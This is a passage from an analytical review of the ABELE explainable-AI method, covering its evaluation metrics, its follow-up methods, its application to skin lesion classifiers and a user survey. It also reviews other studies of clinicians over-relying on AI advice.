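All of these comparisons depend on the units of the maps. Doubling every value on a map doubles the ratio, even though the map still highlights the same areas in the same proportions. ABELE's values are differences in brightness, gradients are changes in class score per unit of brightness, and LIME's values are weights in a linear model. The comparisons are meaningful only if the researchers first put all the maps on a common scale, and they do not say in the paper whether they did.

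ABELE's own figures suggest that the team did some rescaling. Since x[i] is the same for every exemplar, the formula for the map can be rewritten as

s[i] = x[i] − median(h̃ₑ[i])

If noise turns one black pixel white and the exemplars don't change, the picture and the map both change by 255 at that pixel, so the ratio is exactly 1. To bring the ratio down to .380, the exemplars would have to reproduce most of the noise, and a decoder that works from four numbers can hardly draw random specks. The team therefore probably rescaled the maps or the pictures before computing the ratio. It is not known whether the team treated every method's maps the same way. If it didn't, doing so could change the order of the table.

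The definition of "nearby" is also unclear. Guidotti and colleagues set the limit at a distance of 0.1. Even with brightness running from 0 to 1, turning a single black pixel white changes a picture by a distance of 1, ten times the limit. Two different photographs of shoes would be much further apart. Presumably the team measured distance with something other than the stated formula.

#### Steady but wrong

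A stable explanation can still be wrong, since a method that returned a blank map for every picture would get a perfect robustness score of zero. Guidotti and colleagues attribute ABELE's robustness to its autoencoder, a type of network also used to remove noise from images. This could equally be a drawback, because if a black box reacts to noise that the autoencoder filters out, the explanation should change, but ABELE's exemplars may stay the same.

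### Later comparisons

No team independent of ABELE's developers appears to have repeated the 2019 tests or included ABELE in a benchmark of explanation quality. According to KDD Lab, the XAI project planned an infrastructure for benchmarking methods from inside and outside the project. Bodria and colleagues, including Guidotti and Pedreschi, later compared nine saliency methods using insertion and deletion scores, but they left ABELE out.

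Their review does include ABELE's running time, roughly 2,000 seconds per explanation on MNIST and 1,800 on CIFAR-10. LIME took about 1 and 10 seconds respectively, and the fastest gradient methods took well under a tenth of a second. The review also prints one ABELE map, in which green and yellow areas can change and grey areas must stay. Yellow has the opposite meaning in the 2019 paper.

*Explainable AI in Time-Sensitive Scenarios* (Russo, Metta and colleagues, 2025) presents POEM, a follow-up intended mainly to make ABELE faster. Monreale, one of ABELE's developers, is a co-author. POEM stores ABELE explanations in advance and reuses the surrogate from a similar picture. When the team reran ABELE on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters, it took 230 to 335 seconds per explanation on average. POEM cut this by 83 to 96.5 per cent, not counting the time to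 prepare 5,000 ABELE explanations for each black box. At those speeds, the preparation would take about two to three weeks if run one after another.

Russo and colleagues also write that POEM produces more insightful saliency maps than ABELE, but they ran a deletion test only on POEM's maps, so they have no figures for that comparison. Two of their design choices are relevant to ABELE's reliability. POEM sends every new exemplar and counter-exemplar back to the black box to confirm its label, a step missing from the 2019 description of ABELE. They also lowered the discriminator's threshold from ABELE's default of 0.5 to 0.35, after finding that their discriminator gave real MNIST digits a median score of only 0.310. The default would have rejected more than half of those digits.

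The nearest thing to an outside check of ABELE is *Does Target Class Matter?* (2026), in which Kareem, Bosman and colleagues cite ABELE but test five other ways of generating counterfactual images. These images play the same role as ABELE's counter-exemplars. Using MNIST and CIFAR-10, they tried to turn each of 100 pictures into every other class with each method. On MNIST, the most successful method made 69 per cent of the requested changes, although it reached at least one other class for 99 per cent of the pictures. A method can therefore look dependable if nobody checks which classes it reaches, and Guidotti and colleagues did not report this for ABELE.

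Kareem and colleagues also compared several measures of how plausible a generated picture is. Two established measures were almost unrelated, with rank correlations of .014 on MNIST and −.066 on CIFAR-10, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Kareem and colleagues suggest that reliable judgements of plausibility may have to come from people. The 2019 paper does not directly measure the plausibility of ABELE's counter-exemplars, and on this evidence no single score would have been enough to establish it.

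## ABELE on skin lesion images and with human users

The 2019 tests used small pictures and had no human participants. Carlo Metta of ISTI-CNR, working with Guidotti and others, later tried ABELE on photographs of skin lesions and ran a survey in which 156 people used its explanations. The participants' confidence in the classifier rose after they saw the explanations, most of all in the one case where the classifier was wrong.

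### From digits to skin lesions

Metta, Guidotti and colleagues used images from the 2019 challenge of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) in *Exemplars and Counterexemplars Explanations for Image Classifiers, Targeting Skin Lesion Labeling* (2023), the open-access text of a 2021 conference paper. The challenge supplied 25,331 labelled photographs in eight classes, including melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and melanocytic nevus (the ordinary mole). At the 224 × 224 pixels the team used, each photograph has 150,528 colour values, compared with 784 brightness values for an MNIST digit.

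The black box was a 50-layer ResNet already trained to recognise everyday objects. The team replaced its last layer and trained it further on 80 per cent of the labelled photographs. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.838 on the other 20 per cent. Balanced accuracy is the share of each class that the classifier gets right, averaged over the classes, so rare types of lesion count as much as common ones.

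The conference paper also reports a score of 0.488 on the challenge's official test set, which the later journal article omits. Metta and colleagues suggest that a ninth category, for images outside the eight classes, may have lowered the score, but that can explain only part of the drop. If the official score averages all nine categories, a classifier that missed every image in the ninth but kept 0.838 on the rest would score 8 × 0.838 / 9, or about 0.745. A score of 0.488 means that the eight known classes averaged at most 0.549. The classifier was probably wrong much more often on new photographs than 0.838 suggests.

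### Training the autoencoder

An ordinary adversarial autoencoder failed on these photographs because of mode collapse, in which a generative network keeps producing the same few outputs. Once the discriminator accepts an output, the generative network can repeat it. The discriminator should learn to reject the repeats, but it can get stuck, and the two networks may then cycle through a few outputs. A neighbourhood of near-identical lesions would give ABELE's decision tree almost nothing to learn from. Metta and colleagues suspect that the causes include the small number of images, the uneven class sizes, the high resolution and the large number of latent features.

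Their main remedy was to grow the autoencoder in stages. They first trained a small encoder and decoder on photographs shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels. They then added a block of layers to each, kept the weights already learned, and trained again at 14 × 14 pixels. The sixth stage used the full 224 × 224 pixels, so the network learned the broad shape of a lesion before its fine detail. The code stayed at 256 numbers. The discriminator, which takes only codes as input, grew from 500 to 3,000 neurons per layer. Adding layers instead made training less stable. The journal article describes five stages, starting at 14 × 14.

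The team also added random noise to the input photographs and trained the autoencoder to reconstruct them, which discourages it from copying its input. Copying is a particular risk in the first stage, since a 7 × 7 colour image has only 147 values, fewer than the code meant to compress it. Noise with a standard deviation between 0.1 and 0.3 worked about equally well, and stronger noise quickly made the reconstructions worse. The team also added noise to the discriminator's inputs.

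The third technique, minibatch discrimination, lets the discriminator compare all the samples in a training batch. An extra layer measures how close they are to one another, and the discriminator learns to reject batches that are too uniform. The technique matters most for small batches, which are more prone to collapse. The team had to use small batches because large images fill the memory.

With these changes, the autoencoder's root mean square error ranged from 0.08 for the most common class to 0.24 for the rarest, so the explanations are likely to be least reliable for rare lesions. If the team scaled brightness from 0 to 1, these errors equal about 20 and 61 on the 0 to 255 scale. The error for the rarest class would then be worse than the 45 that ABELE's earlier autoencoder scored on new CIFAR-10 pictures. Metta and colleagues do not report how often the ResNet gave a decoded copy the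 same label as the original.

*Exemplars and Counterexemplars Explanations for Skin Lesion Classifiers* (Metta, Guidotti and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting interface, which shows the photograph and its label, a saliency map, several exemplars and a counter-exemplar. In the journal version, the counter-exemplar comes from the neighbourhood, so the black box has already confirmed its label.

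One example in the conference paper is a mole that the ResNet labelled correctly. Its neighbourhood of 100 generated images contained 41 moles, 26 benign keratoses, 18 basal cell carcinomas, 11 dermatofibromas and 4 actinic keratoses. The tree's rule for "mole" had six conditions, and violating the one on latent feature 7 was enough to change the tree's prediction to "basal cell carcinoma". None of the 100 images was labelled melanoma, the diagnosis that a doctor examining a mole most needs to rule out. Their absence does not show that the classifier was far from labelling the mole a melanoma, because the genetic search rewards every change of label equally.

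### Diffusion models as an alternative

Some newer work generates counterfactual images with diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, trained one on skin lesions at 128 × 128 pixels. It has seven controls, one for each feature on a dermatologists' checklist, such as pigmentation or visible blood vessels. Turning up one control and querying a classifier shows how the classifier responds to a change in a named feature, whereas ABELE's latent features are unnamed.

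This generator also needed fixes. At first, 78.5 to 84.8 per cent of its typical melanoma and benign images had colours outside the range of 99 per cent of real photographs. Correcting the average colour of the starting noise cut this to 6.6 to 13.3 per cent. The controls also interfered with each other. The pigmentation control changed a second evaluator's score for "blue-whitish veil", another checklist feature, more than twice as much as it changed that evaluator's pigmentation score.

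The more important difference from the ABELE work is that Rahman and colleagues trained classifiers to detect one known feature each and checked whether their method identified it. Their initial design failed the rule they had fixed in advance. After they matched the training images more carefully, the method identified the right feature in all 16 classifiers. Classifiers trained on shuffled labels could also produce statistically significant responses, so significance alone was not enough. Metta and colleagues ran no such test on ABELE, and without one, realistic images do not show that an explanation is correct.

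*Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers* (2025) instead uses the diffusion model itself as the classifier. The model reconstructs a photograph under each possible diagnosis and picks the diagnosis with the smallest error. It can also redraw a melanoma as a healthy lesion by changing its colour and intensity. This avoids training a second network for the explanations, but it does not help a hospital explain a classifier it already has.

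### Deletion and insertion scores

Metta, Beretta and colleagues (2023), in *Improving trust and confidence in medical skin lesion diagnosis*, the journal article, compared ABELE's saliency maps with those of LIME and LORE. The deletion score removes pixels from the photograph, starting with those that the map ranks highest, and tracks the classifier's score for the original class. If p(f) is that score after a fraction f of the pixels has gone, then

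deletion = ∫₀¹ p(f) df

A good map gives a low result, because the class score falls early. If p falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.1 over the first fifth of the pixels and then stays there, the area is 0.18. If the same fall takes until the last pixel, the area is 0.5. The insertion score is measured by adding pixels to an empty or degraded image, and a high result is better. The article describes adding pixels "in order of increasing importance", but this is probably a mistake, since a fast early rise is a good sign only if the most important pixels come first.

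These are the means over 200 photographs:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.736 | 0.417 |
| LORE | 0.711 | 0.471 |
| ABELE | 0.461 | 0.748 |

ABELE clearly outperforms LIME and LORE on both, but they are weak baselines here because they score whole segments of the image, so their maps cannot pick out small details. The comparison left out pixel-attribution methods such as integrated gradients, which also work on a ResNet. Metta and colleagues describe the maps from such methods as "scattered and not easy to read", but this does not show how well they would score. In the 2019 tests, plain gradients beat ABELE on coherence for two of the three datasets.

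ABELE's map also consists of positive and negative differences in brightness, and the article does not explain how the team turned these into a ranking of importance. Nieradzik and colleagues identified a further weakness of deletion tests, which is that a class score may fall because the damaged photograph looks strange. Fine-grained maps could make this worse because the test then removes scattered pixels. This weakness would not readily explain ABELE's high insertion score, though, so that score is better evidence that its maps mark something the classifier uses.

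### The survey

The survey had ten cases, each with four steps:

1. Participants saw an unlabelled lesion with two exemplars and two counter-exemplars, and chose between two diagnoses.
2. They saw a lesion with the classifier's label and rated their confidence in the label from 0 to 100.
3. They saw the same lesion and label with ABELE's explanation and rated their confidence again.
4. They rated how much the exemplars and counter-exemplars had helped and how far they trusted the explanations.

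Participants signed up online and could skip questions. The team kept everyone who completed at least one case, so some of the 156 people may not have rated every case. About a quarter had studied medicine or dermatology.

In the first step, participants chose correctly 82.02 per cent of the time. Medical specialists scored 91.26 per cent and everyone else 78.67 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Metta and colleagues say this supports their hypothesis that the explanations help people to classify lesions, at least among experts. But no group did the task without explanations, so the survey cannot show how much ABELE improved the scores. Dermatologists can often tell two kinds of lesion apart unaided. Other participants could do well by picking the diagnosis whose sample pictures looked most like the lesion, without learning how the classifier works.

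Average confidence in the classifier rose from 67.69 to 77.12 between the second and third steps. This comparison also has no control group, so some of the rise could come from participants seeing the same lesion twice or guessing what the researchers hoped to find. Participants rated exemplars as more helpful than counter-exemplars, although counter-exemplars are the part of the explanation that shows what would change the decision.

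### The misclassified case

In nine of the ten cases the classifier's label was correct. For case six, the team deliberately chose a lesion that the classifier had got wrong, and showed the wrong label followed by exemplars and counter-exemplars that supported it. Confidence rose by 21.95 points, more than in any other case. The table sets case six beside the average of the other nine, calculated from the article's figures for each case:

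| | Experts, before | Experts, after | Others, before | Others, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine correct labels, average | 73.2 | 80.7 | 68.9 | 77.1 |
| Case six, wrong label | 39.2 | 61.8 | 54.4 | 76.3 |
| Difference | 34.0 | 18.9 | 14.5 | 0.8 |

Before seeing the explanation, both groups were suspicious of the wrong label. Afterwards, the non-experts trusted it almost exactly as much as the correct ones, and the gap between the experts' confidence in the correct labels and in the wrong one shrank by nearly half.

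*Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (Metta, Beretta and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the journal article, suggests that people reject a wrong suggestion at first but "adapt and reset their knowledge baseline" when more wrong suggestions follow. The journal article keeps this interpretation, in which repetition leads people to accept the wrong suggestions.

Another possibility is that the pictures themselves persuaded people. When the classifier mislabels a lesion, ABELE's exemplars show the viewer several similar lesions with the same wrong label, which looks like independent support. But these lesions are synthetic, so no doctor has diagnosed them, and their labels come from the same classifier. Exemplars therefore cannot contradict the classifier, whereas photographs of real lesions with biopsy results could have.

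The two accounts are compatible, and in both the explanation made an error more convincing. Telling them apart would require a group that saw the wrong label repeated without pictures. Confidence may also have risen so much simply because it started low, but that is less likely for the experts. They also began cases eight and nine below 60, and their confidence then rose by only 7 points in one and fell by 2 in the other.

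Metta and colleagues also report that experts lost trust after the error. Their average rating fell from 78.04 in the first five cases to 63.95 in the last four. The text describes this as declining confidence in the classifier, but according to the figure's caption, the ratings concern ABELE's explanations. The experts' ratings of the classifier before they saw the explanations fell less, from an average of 76.0 to 69.6. In case seven, straight after the error, this rating was 94.0. Nobody had told the experts that case six was wrong, and the later drop may just mean that some of the last lesions were harder to judge.

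The article concludes that explanations improve trust and confidence, as does *Advancing Dermatological Diagnostics* (2024), which Giannotti co-wrote. Confidence did go up, but the XAI project's stated aim was calibrated trust, which should go up when the classifier is right and down when it is wrong. Only case six could test whether trust goes down when the classifier is wrong, and the result went the wrong way. This is a clear warning that ABELE can mislead people, though one case is too few to estimate how often.

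### Over-reliance in other studies

People often follow wrong advice from a machine even when it comes without an explanation. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced. An explanation would therefore be valuable if it helped people notice errors.

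The evidence that explanations do this is mixed. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that Jabbour and colleagues found that biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and that visual explanations did not remove the effect. But *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, cites a study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. The review also links over-reliance to explanations that users find highly reassuring.

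Average results can hide a failure to distinguish correct AI advice from wrong advice. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), richer explanations of AI advice raised "appropriate reliance", meaning following correct advice and overriding wrong advice, from 61.8 to 66.9 per cent. But participants had become no better at telling the two apart. They agreed with the AI more often, which raised the score because the advice was usually right. In the ABELE survey, nine out of ten labels were correct, so a general rise in confidence would also look like an improvement.

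*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measured the effects of correct and wrong advice separately. When advice came with a supporting citation, physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77 per cent of the time instead of 34, but physicians who had been right resisted wrong advice only 35 per cent of the time instead of 92. Citations differ from ABELE's exemplar images, but both make advice look better supported.

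Two recent imaging studies tested whether people are more accurate with a prediction and an explanation than with a prediction alone. The ABELE survey made that comparison only for confidence. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) had 76 dermatologists diagnose lesions first with the AI's label and then with an explanation as well. The explanation named features that dermatologists recognise and marked where they were. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent, although 20 participants did worse. The dermatologists saw the same images in both rounds, so a second look may account for part of the gain. An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), had 116 clinicians and included an initial round without AI. Adding explanations to the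 AI's label raised their trust and confidence, but Chanda and colleagues note that the gain in accuracy was not statistically significant.

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations that are closer to ABELE's because they compare a scan with parts of earlier images. Ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound. Seeing the AI's prediction reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding the explanation reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further change was not statistically significant. The explanations made the clinicians slightly more confident, but had no significant effect on how much they relied on the model or trusted it. With ten participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect. The effect of explanations also varied widely between clinicians, and one clinician's rate of agreement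 with the model rose from 49 to 98 per cent when explanations were added.

Practice may not solve the problem for lay users. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK a series of 15 skin lesion predictions, each with a saliency map and a reliability score. They found no evidence that participants' trust became better calibrated over the series. Telling participants in advance that small distortions of a photograph could change the prediction had some effect on their ratings, while showing them examples of good or bad predictions had little.

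Medical training seems to offer some protection against wrong advice. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarises dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues, who found that lay people given explanations were more prone to automation bias, while experienced physicians coped better with incorrect advice. The experts in the ABELE survey likewise ended up less confident in the wrong label than the other participants, at 61.8 against 76.3. But they had started out more doubtful, and the explanation raised their confidence by as much as it raised the other participants'.
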